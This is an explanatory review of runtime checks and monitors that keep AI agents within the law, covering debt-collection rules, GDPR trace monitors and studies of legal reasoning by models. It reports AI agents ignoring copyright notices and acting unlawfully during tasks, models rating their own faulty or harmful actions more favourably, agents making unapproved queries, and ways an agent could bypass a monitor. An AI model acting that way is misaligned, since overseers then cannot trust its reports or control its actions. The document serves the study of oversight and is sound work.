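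The weights are invented, and the commentary provides none. According to the commentary, the factors may matter alone or together, to varying degrees, and the list isn't complete. A firm could fit weights to court judgments, but the calls disputed in court aren't a representative sample. The four groups strictly concern only telephone calls, so the designer is extending them by applying them to the general ban. If the designer counts emails but forgets texts, a collector that sends dozens of texts a day scores zero, even though the commentary gives a similar example of likely harassment.

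Adding points also handles excuses badly. The commentary lists factors that may rebut the presumption of a violation, such as a connection with active litigation. In one example, a consumer speaks to the collector on a Friday, which starts the seven-day wait. On Monday the collector learns that a payment has failed and the creditor will charge a late fee unless the consumer pays by Tuesday. A call to warn the consumer breaks the waiting rule, but the reason for it counts in the collector's favour. A strict limit would block the call and leave the consumer with the fee. If a good reason subtracted points from the score, one helpful call could offset a week of abusive ones. A better design shows the reason to a reviewer as a separate fact and ensures that a reviewer is available before Tuesday.

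For these reasons, a score is better used to choose which cases a person reviews than to decide them. The firm can use it to rank thousands of proposed messages by facts that are relevant under the commentary. A mistake in the weights then wastes a reviewer's time or causes a case to be missed, but it doesn't become the firm's definition of harassment.

The general ban depends only on the natural consequences of conduct, so designers don't have to decide what an agent intends. The rule on repeated calls does require an "intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", and it is unclear what that would mean for software. O'Keefe and colleagues report that most workshop participants would attribute to an AI system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour, although many doubted that such systems have mental states at all. Even for repeated calls, though, anyone trying to rebut the presumption of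 compliance can rely on an assumption that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions. A check can therefore focus on what the agent is about to do and how it would affect the consumer.

### Asking models what is reasonable

A designer who needs to judge how conduct affects people could ask a language model how people would see it. Researchers have tested this mainly with "reasonable", the most common standard in law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Twenty-six models from 2024 and 2025 answered the "reasonable" version 20 times each, without showing any reasoning.

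Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers broadly track people's. Many of the differences were moderate, but the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions. The spread of answers also differed on 20 questions, usually because the models agreed with one another more than people did. Several of the differences favoured governments or companies.

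| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

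The detention figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no average was "wildly divergent". The models may have recalled the 90-day "removal period" in US immigration law. They may also have recalled California law on landlords, which presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, since almost all of them answered 24 hours to that question. Patel and colleagues think the answers are unlikely to be in the training data, but the figures for these two questions are in well-known statutes. If the models did recall them, the apparent bias towards government comes partly from existing law, and the models were answering a question about a standard with a rule.

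This uniformity is partly an advantage for a runtime check, since two consumers in the same position get the same treatment. But a model with a mistaken cut-off repeats the mistake in every case, and a second model may well share it, whereas human reviewers who disagree err in both directions.

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of other groups. On one measure of similarity, for example, the average was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The questions gave almost no context, so the study provides little evidence of how a model would judge a full record of calls and emails.

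*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used richer scenarios, repeating three published experiments with models in place of people. Each judgement came from a fresh session with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. In an experiment on negligence, participants judged someone who had failed to take a precaution. People cared more about whether others took the precaution than about whether it was worth its cost, which is what textbooks emphasise. On a 21-point scale, they judged the failure 5.0 points more harshly when 90% of others took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The models ranked the two considerations in the same order but reacted more strongly to both (9.7 and 4.4 points).

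A second experiment is closer to the work of a compliance check because it concerned consent. A customer bought a product mainly to earn reward points. The clerk lied about what the product was in one version, and about whether it earned points in the other. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they saw more consent in that version. The models reproduced this odd pattern, but their ratings were much lower than people's.

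| Average rating of consent, from 1 to 7 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Lie about the reward points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

Suppose a check treats any rating above 4, the midpoint, as consent. On these averages, people would find consent when the clerk lied about the points, and the models would find it in neither case. A model can therefore correctly judge which of two situations is worse and still misclassify one of them under the legal standard. Arbel acknowledges that the size of the effects should limit how people use the models. A deployer could compensate by having people rate a sample of its own cases and setting the threshold to match, but would have to repeat this whenever it changed models.

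In the third experiment, about a fee hidden in small print, Arbel compared the models' ratings with those of ordinary people and lawyers. All eight models, like both groups, rated the fee as more enforceable than consensual and more consensual than fair. Five models were closer overall to ordinary people and three to the lawyers, but that split could easily be chance. A deployer can't assume that a model will rate terms like either group by default.

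Even perfectly imitating ordinary people might be the wrong goal. In 1903 Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that common practice may be evidence of what people ought to do but doesn't set the standard. Ordinary people seem to mix what is common with what ought to be done when they judge what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues cite a survey by Kevin Tobia in which the amounts people called reasonable fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

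A further reason for doubt is that machines may be able to do better than people. O'Keefe and colleagues report a proposal to call an AI system's behaviour unreasonable if it causes injury more often than human and AI actors, taken together, do in the same activity. The standard would rise automatically as machines improve. It works best for accidents that are counted reliably, such as car crashes. In debt collection, many people who feel harassed never complain, so a firm could appear to meet the standard when it doesn't. An injury rate also doesn't determine whether a runtime check should allow the next call. Another proposal would consider both the AI system and its developer, and the developer would owe less care the more reasonably the system behaved.

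In *Jeter v. Credit Bureau* (1985), a US federal appeals court held that judges should view claims under the harassment ban from the perspective of a consumer who is relatively susceptible to harassment. A model that accurately predicts how the average adult would react to a message could therefore pass messages that the law forbids. The people who rate a deployer's sample cases should have that susceptible consumer in mind, and the deployer should choose its threshold accordingly.

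## How far a language model's own legal judgement can be trusted

A language model that applies the harassment ban has to know the law and apply it the same way each time. If the model is also the agent, it has to obey the law while it tries to finish a task. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. GPT-4.1 scores 83.1% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. But *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had it carry out ordinary office requests under EU law, and it acted lawfully in only 49.5% of trials.

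### Knowing the law

LegalBench tests skills such as recalling rules, interpreting clauses and predicting outcomes. In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed LegalBench scores of 64.4% for GPT-3.5, 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 86.0% for GPT-5 and 88.6% for the leader, Claude Fable 5. Grades on law school exams have risen similarly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

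Most of the gain on LegalBench came early, and some of the remaining errors are debatable. One sample question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice of a new lawsuit. Rule 5, which covers later papers in the case, was marked wrong, although the question doesn't specify the kind of notice.

Models score lower on harder tests. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, agents search case law and the web to answer questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passes only if it contains every element the lawyers consider essential, about nine per question on average. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, at 55.8%, and the pooled rate for all the models was 28.4%. Later that month, the best agent passed 27.1% of tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which tests legal work with documents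 and spreadsheets.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures a lot. An agent that got each element right 94% of the time, independently, would pass only about 56% of the research questions. Vals AI defends the method on the grounds that a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point. A runtime check fails in the same way when a model applies the seven-call presumption but omits the seven-day wait after a conversation, and so approves a call it should have stopped.

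On the research questions, the models did best at working out how regulations and agency guidance fit together (37.8%). They did worst on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states (20.7%), and every model scored lower on these than on the rest. A deployer can therefore expect a model to be better at applying a single regulation than at resolving a conflict between several.

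Results from one legal system may not carry over to another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions that needed a written answer, no model averaged more than about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, which was scored by how closely the answer agreed with an expert's reference answer. Only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct, and the others were the wrong provision or didn't exist. The models whose answers stuck most closely to the question tended to be less accurate, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a fluent, relevant explanation as evidence that the verdict is right.

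Invented legal sources are the best-known failure. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but it is hard to say how much the same products have improved. An October 2025 comparison using 200 questions on US law found that AI tools equalled or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), but the market-leading tools didn't take part (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

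Later ChatGPT models give false case citations much less often than the earliest ones, but progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The study does not cover models from 2026.

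Liu and colleagues counted only cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the reference. A program can find most of these by looking them up. A real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for is harder to notice. Demir cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by 19 October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

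In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models were wrong about 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned and 14.8% of the statutes. They made fewer such errors when the prompt included the relevant law. Supplying the legal text also helped when models translated law into code.

The text also has to be the right version, because models' preference for newer law, described earlier, can be strong. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations each got more than 70% of cases right when the new law applied and less than 25% when the old law did. The gap persisted in the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and more effort didn't reliably help. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got 40.6% of the old-law cases right at low effort and 32.9% at maximum effort.

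### Giving the same answer twice

A model that can state a rule correctly may still apply it differently to two consumers in the same position. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned real cases into 500 hard questions about which side should win. They asked each model the same questions repeatedly, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

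Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's legal judgement. Some US judges have asked chatbots for the "ordinary meaning" of a legal term, and *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In one example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline, and a child is later hurt on it. The researchers put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "yes or no", "no or yes" and "do you agree". A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

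That figure overstates the problem for a deployer today. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would also confuse people, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. With its best wording and a cut-off fitted to people's answers, it matched the majority of people in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

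Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could go "prompt shopping", rephrasing a question until the model gives the desired answer. A firm that checks its own agent could do this without meaning to. If the sales team complains that the check blocks too many calls, an engineer may adjust the prompt until the complaints stop, changing the firm's reading of the law without asking a lawyer. It would be safer to treat the prompt as part of the legal interpretation by giving it a version number, having a lawyer approve it and rerunning a set of old cases after every change.

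The deployer can also test each borderline case in several wordings and escalate it if the verdict changes. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as the very consistent judge in Im's customer-service experiments showed.

### Choosing an answer when none is right

A check often has to find a legal basis for an action, such as an exception that permits a call or a consent that covers a data transfer. It also has to recognise when there isn't one.

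Demir tested a similar skill with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model chooses which of five holdings (points of law decided by a case) the court cited it for. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

Six text-generating models still chose a holding in many of those 1,670 passages, from 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best performer, to 85.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the worst. All six chose the same substitute holding for a passage about whether a court should introduce a new remedy at a late stage. In the Colombian study, models also regularly missed "none of the above" when it was correct.

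Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option rather than text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the 1,670 passages. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the passages where the right holding was available, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%.

Demir then accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the decision model pplx-decider agreed, and sent every disagreement to a person. The results cover 3,720 passages, only some of which contain the right holding.

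| | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second model added only about 1% to the cost of running Gemini. Requiring agreement avoided 9.0 wrong citations per 100 passages and added 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation does slightly more harm than a needless review. In legal work it usually does far more. Reviewers would have more work than the table suggests, because "needless" covers only passages where the right holding was present. A person would also have to review passages where the two models disagree and no holding fits, which Demir counts as correct outcomes.

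These results probably understate what the best models can do. Demir chose cheaper models, ran them at their lowest reasoning setting above none, and asked them to answer with only a letter. A leading model with time to reason might recognise a missing authority much more often. More reasoning might not help, though. Demir cites a study of 20 datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The test also covers only one way for authority to be missing. A real check may instead involve an overruled case or a rule from the wrong state.

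The lesson for deployers is to make "no exception applies" an explicit option and to test the check on cases where that is the right answer. The blocking thresholds described earlier also require an estimate of how likely an action is to be illegal, which decision models' probabilities could provide. Jev's stated probabilities were off by 5.6 percentage points on average, which is small enough to be useful. But Demir cites other work in which such probabilities shifted with the wording of the question, and in which Jev still gave confident answers when it had no relevant information.

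### Obeying the law during a task

Agents break rules that they could state correctly if asked. To measure this, Lichkovski and colleagues wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600, covering data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. None asked for anything illegal, and each could be completed lawfully. Software checked the values in the agent's tool calls against a list of unlawful ones based on EU legislation.

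| Model | Lawful trials |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% |

The paper's text gives a gap of 27.4 points between the best and worst models, but its table shows 17.2 points. Each model's score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable. Model size made no consistent difference, as the three Qwen models show.

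The researchers also added the relevant EU articles to Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt and told it to comply with them, but its results hardly changed. They tested only one model this way, so the finding is weak evidence about prompts in general.

The benchmark has several other limits. Expanding the requests lowered their quality, and in the worst category only about 30% of trials included the tool call that the test needed, so the researchers discarded the rest. They also looked only at the agent's first response, so they would have discarded the trial of a careful agent that began by asking whether a customer had consented. The test therefore probably makes careful agents look worse than they are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current rates.

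*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) used somewhat newer models and a longer task, and compared the models with people. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 chose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a folder of 100 public-domain photographs and 100 copyrighted ones that looked much the same. The models could read a copyright notice in each file's metadata and could always complete the task lawfully. The table shows how often the models and 176 people without legal training chose a copyrighted picture, with the range across tasks and models.

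| Instruction | Proprietary models | Open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Respect intellectual property | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| The work is urgent | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent that ignored the law and chose at random would break it about half the time. Without an instruction about copyright, the worst models did no better, and people did only slightly better. When told to respect copyright, people made almost no mistakes. The figures for people are rough, because each combination of task and instruction had only about 15 participants.

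The proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user dismissed licensing than when the user didn't mention it. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make these models more careful. The open-weight models mostly did what the user wanted.

Hui and colleagues then read the traces of 100 violations. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25%, it saw the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already cleared everything in the project folder, and sometimes because it had lost track of which pictures were restricted. In roughly 10%, it acknowledged the risk but put the user's wishes first.

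Much of this is carelessness, which code can fix. Every restricted picture carried a notice, so a deterministic check that read the notice before accepting a picture would have stopped every violation in this setting, including those where the user had told the agent not to worry. The check also wouldn't depend on the prompt mentioning copyright. But when Hui and colleagues removed the notices, many models did substantially worse, and a check that relied on the notices would have failed too.

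The copyright instruction helped far more than the legislation in Lichkovski's test, possibly because it pointed to something the agent could look up before acting, whereas Lichkovski and colleagues scored only the agent's first response. A short instruction may also be easier to act on than several articles of legislation.

Developers may be making the problem worse by rewarding agents only for completing tasks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that agents judged only on success learn to neglect rules that nobody measures. It proposes a benchmark that evaluates an agent's whole trace on tasks where completing the work conflicts with obeying the rules.

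### Asking a model to judge its own work

If an agent may overlook the law while it works, a simple remedy is to have it check each action before taking it. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own, which weakens this kind of check because the agent is judging its own actions.

In one test, models wrote software patches and rated how likely they were to be correct. When the models saw the patches in a fresh conversation, they rated working patches above faulty ones 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same response in which they wrote it, mostly because they gave faulty patches higher ratings. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. More reasoning didn't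 consistently reduce this bias towards their own work.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. It was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted another model's action into the conversation. A deployer that tests a self-check on stored examples will probably get better results than it will see in use, so it should test the check on the agent's own actions. Khullar and colleagues studied code and computer use, and the bias may be larger or smaller for legal questions.

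A separate model avoids this bias, but it may share the agent's misunderstandings. When models in the Colombian study got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. A vote among a few strong models might do better, but it couldn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

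Using another developer's model as the second model only partly solves the problem. It reduces the preference for agents from the same family, but Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability tended to give similar answers regardless of who made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Demir's figures indicate roughly how much shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. On its own, pplx-decider cited a wrong holding in about 26% of passages, and Gemini did so in 18.4%. They agreed on the same wrong holding in 9.4%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 5% of passages, and they would agree on the same wrong holding even less often. Adding the second model still halved the number of wrong citations, which is good value for its price, but a deployer that multiplies the two error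 rates will expect far more protection than it gets.

A check that doesn't rely on a language model is more likely to catch mistakes that models share. Plain code can count calls or read a copyright notice, and a database can confirm that a case exists. When a check requires judgement, a person who sees the facts before seeing the model's verdict is more useful than a third or fourth model.

### What happens when violations are rare

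A check's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and the share of actions that are unlawful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of which are unlawful, and a check catches 95% of the unlawful actions but wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. The check catches 95 of the 100 unlawful actions but also flags 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

Few model-based legal checks are likely to be this accurate. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems that look for false citations in legal briefs. One system, using GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. The researchers had planted errors in the briefs, making about a quarter of the citations false. In ordinary briefs with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false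 alarms.

The deployer can change the balance by combining checks or choosing which actions to examine. The table uses the same 10,000 actions, and each check has the same accuracy as before.

| Arrangement | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Two checks with unrelated errors, flag if both object | 90 | 10 | 25 | 78% |
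| Two checks with unrelated errors, flag if either objects | Almost 100 | Almost 0 | 965 | 9% |
| Two checks with identical errors | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| One check on 1,000 riskier actions that include 80 of the violations | 76 | 24 | 46 | 62% |

The errors of two real models will be partly correlated. Checking only the riskier actions sharply reduces false alarms but misses every violation among the rest. A debt collector might accept missed violations of formatting rules but still check every message that discloses a debt.

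These numbers also help in deciding what should happen to a flagged action. With a single check, a flagged action has a 16% chance of being unlawful, and an action that passes has about a 0.05% chance. Under the invented costs used earlier to set thresholds, a flagged email that might reveal a debt to a stranger should go to a reviewer, while a flagged notice that may have a formatting defect should still go out. Automatically blocking all 590 flagged actions would stop 495 lawful ones, some of which the law may require. Having a person review them all, at three minutes each, would take almost 30 hours, and a reviewer who finds that five out of six flags are wrong may start approving them without reading.

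False alarms matter less when violations are common. If agents broke a rule in 40% of actions, as many did in the copyright test, the same check would catch 3,800 violations, miss 200 and raise 300 false alarms, so 93% of its flags would be correct. With violations that common, the firm should fix the agent or stop using it for the task.

A deployer therefore needs to know its own rate of violations, and the log of flagged actions won't show it, because the check let the missed violations pass. People can review a random sample of the actions that passed, but the sample has to be large. In the original example, a sample of 500 would have only about a 24% chance of including any of the 5 missed violations. The deployer should also run the check on actions that a lawyer has already judged unlawful, in a copy of the system that can't place real calls. This is faster, but a check that catches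 95 out of 100 such actions could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

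## Establishing the facts and blocking the action

To prevent a violation, a check has to sit between the agent and its tools, so that a forbidden call never reaches the tool. Instead of the tool's result, the agent receives an error message, usually with a reason, and can try something else.

The agent must also have no other route to the tool. If it can run its own programs and has the password to the telephone system, it can dial without going through the check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that can add the password or key to a web request after approving it. The agent then never needs to hold the key, and a request that bypasses the monitor fails.

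A well-placed check still needs the right facts, including earlier events that a filter misses when it looks at one message at a time. Kahani and colleagues measured this weakness in Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data. Users who tried to make a shop's agent send marketing emails without consent succeeded in 98% of conversations despite Presidio, which can recognise an email address but keeps no record of whether its owner agreed to marketing.

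### Four data protection duties as tests on a trace

C-Trace, the monitor that Kahani and colleagues built, keeps such a record. It turns an agent's run into a sequence of six kinds of events: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels each event with the personal data it carries, such as an email address, and the purposes it serves, such as customer support. The firm lists its declared purposes, the data each purpose needs and the purpose of each tool.

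C-Trace checks four duties from the GDPR at every event. The events, in order, are e₁, e₂ and so on. Each event e has two sets of labels, data(e) and purposes(e), and needed(p) is the data that purpose p requires.

| Duty | Condition |
|---|---|
| Consent | If data(eᵢ) isn't empty, then for every p in purposes(eᵢ) that requires consent, some earlier eⱼ (j < i) records consent to p. |
| Purpose limitation | Every p in purposes(e) is on the firm's list of declared purposes. |
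| Data minimisation | If e is a tool call, everything in data(e) belongs to needed(p) for at least one p in purposes(e). |
| Erasure | If eᵢ is an erasure request from person s, no later eⱼ (j > i) discloses an identifier of s. |

Some purposes don't require consent because the firm relies on another legal basis. In the example that follows, customer support counts as the shop's "legitimate interest".

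The shop declares three purposes: support, sales and marketing. Support and sales need an email address and an order number, while marketing needs only an email address. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order with the email address and order number, then issues the refund. Every event passes the runtime checks.

| The customer's next request | The agent's next event | Result |
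|---|---|---|
| Sign me up for marketing, I agreed to it yesterday | A call to the marketing email tool | Fails consent, because the trace contains no consent to marketing |
| Send my details to your analytics system | An export for the purpose "analytics" | Fails purpose limitation, because the shop never declared that purpose |
| Add my date of birth and identity number to the look-up | A look-up with four kinds of data | Fails data minimisation, because support needs only two |
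| Delete my data, and then: read my details back to me | A reply containing the customer's email address | Fails erasure |

C-Trace can block the event or, if the firm has set up a rule for this, remove the offending data and check again. In the third case, it could remove the date of birth and identity number and let the look-up proceed. Blocked events go into a separate log for reviewers, and the agent continues from a trace that omits them.

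Kahani and colleagues present these conditions as one reasonable reading of the GDPR, which a deployer can replace. Some of them need revision. Any earlier consent satisfies the first condition, even if the customer has since withdrawn it, and the GDPR lets customers withdraw consent at any time. A deployer should test the latest consent entry instead. The third condition lets a call with two purposes carry everything that either purpose needs, so a firm that labels its tools with many purposes weakens the check.

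### Consent from a ledger

C-Trace records consent only when the application's own consent mechanism does, for example when the customer ticks an opt-in box or the firm's consent ledger has an entry. A user message such as "I agreed yesterday" is not enough. If it is true, the ledger should have an entry, and if there isn't one, the customer can tick the box now. If software inferred consent from the conversation, anyone could bypass the check by typing a plausible sentence.

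*Reason Less, Verify More* gives some evidence for this approach. In one simulated conversation, a customer makes false claims to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. A gate that looked up the booking in the database led to the right outcome in all 16 runs. Without gates, agents reached that outcome in at most one of 16 runs.

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's statements. Trusting the user is reasonable when the agent asks "Shall I cancel this booking?" and the user says "yes", because saying yes is the confirmation. There is less reason to trust "I agreed yesterday", which only reports something that happened elsewhere. NOMOS also lets each confirmation authorize only one attempt. In one run, a customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gate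 blocked the agent's second attempt. Blocking the retry was inconvenient, but a retry can differ from what the customer approved.

A check can also go wrong when it relies on official records. The NOMOS rule for bank payments allows transfers to anyone in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that a stranger who sends the customer an unsolicited payment would then appear as a known contact. The rule would be safer if it allowed transfers only to people the customer had already paid.

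### What labelling errors cost

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a medical records system and a bank that checks new customers' identities. Each agent faced 400 hostile dialogues, in which a user tried to make it breach one of the four duties. The researchers ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini and set them up never to refuse a request, so only the monitor could prevent a violation.

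With perfect labels, C-Trace missed no violations and raised no false alarms. This is true by construction, because any violation in a correctly labelled trace fails one of the conditions. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would perform with real labels.

The researchers then removed data labels at random to see how many violations C-Trace would miss. In a separate test, they added wrong labels at random to see how many ordinary conversations it would flag. The table gives the worst result among the agents and duties.

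| Share of labels damaged | Violations missed | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 12% | up to 16% |
| 25% | up to 33% | up to 24% |
| 50% | up to 60% | up to 54% |

If the label "email address" disappears from a marketing email, the message seems to contain no personal data and passes the check. If a wrong "date of birth" label appears on an order look-up, the agent seems to be collecting too much data. The bank's agent had no false alarms at any error rate, probably because identity checks need most kinds of data.

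These figures are rough because there were only 50 ordinary conversations per agent, so 16% is eight conversations and the true rate could be from about 8% to 29%. Real errors are also less random, since software that fails to recognise an address in an unfamiliar format will fail every time it sees that format. The researchers also never damaged the purpose labels, which is why C-Trace missed no breaches of purpose limitation. A marketing email labelled "support" would pass both the consent and purpose conditions.

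Even when the labels are perfect, people can disagree about what the law requires. Kahani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the relevant GDPR articles and judge 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with the test's scoring on 100% of the erasure cases, 99% for data minimisation, 91% for purpose limitation and 71% for consent. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on consent to real doubt about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by a small model. But if the researchers are right, better labelling software won't resolve the disagreement, and a lawyer has to decide which messages count as marketing.

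### Other enforcement designs

Other systems differ in what their rules can express and in what has to be correct for the rules to work.

| System | What a rule can express | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event, conditions and a response, such as asking the user | The code that tests each condition |
| C-Trace | Conditions on earlier events, data and purposes | The labels and the consent ledger |
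| NOMOS | Fixed conditions on particular tool calls | Tool results and the reading of users' messages |
| FORGE | Conditions on everything that may have influenced an action, across several agents | The record of events and their connections |
| ShieldAgent | Weighted rules about an agent's actions | A language model's findings of fact, and the weights |

AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, is the easiest to read, but someone still has to write code for a condition such as "the recipient is a family member". A language model can draft the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for agents controlling simulated robots, 95.6% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

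FORGE records which events may have influenced which others. Suppose one agent reads a patient's file and sends a summary to a second agent, which drafts an email to an outside company. The email tool's input doesn't show where the text came from. Two rules can trace it:

```
sensitive(e) if e is the content of a patient file
sensitive(e) if e depends on f, and sensitive(f)

deny(e) if e is an email to an outsider, and sensitive(e)
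```

The second line applies repeatedly, so the label passes from the file to the summary and then to the email. FORGE treats everything in a model's context as a possible influence on its output, so it also blocks an email that doesn't use the file if the file was in the agent's context.

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to enforce approvals in a multi-agent system for drug safety research. An agent needed a supervisor's approval in the current session before it could query a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With enforcement, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Consent that covers only one debt or one week could be checked in the same way.

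*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, and learns a weight for each rule from data. When the protected agent proposes an action, a language model uses tools to decide which facts are true. The software then gives each possible situation a probability proportional to exp(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …), where the *w*s are the weights of the rules that the situation obeys. The action may proceed if its probability isn't too far below that of doing nothing. In tests on web agents under attack, the system found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

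Weights are poorly suited to law because breaking a low-weight rule may reduce the probability so little that the action still passes. That can be acceptable for a company guideline, but a statute is just as binding however little weight the training data gave it. Palumbo and colleagues list ShieldAgent's enforcement as deterministic, while Yu and colleagues class it with systems that rely on a model at runtime. Yu and colleagues' description is more useful to a deployer because a model's mistake about the facts can change the verdict.

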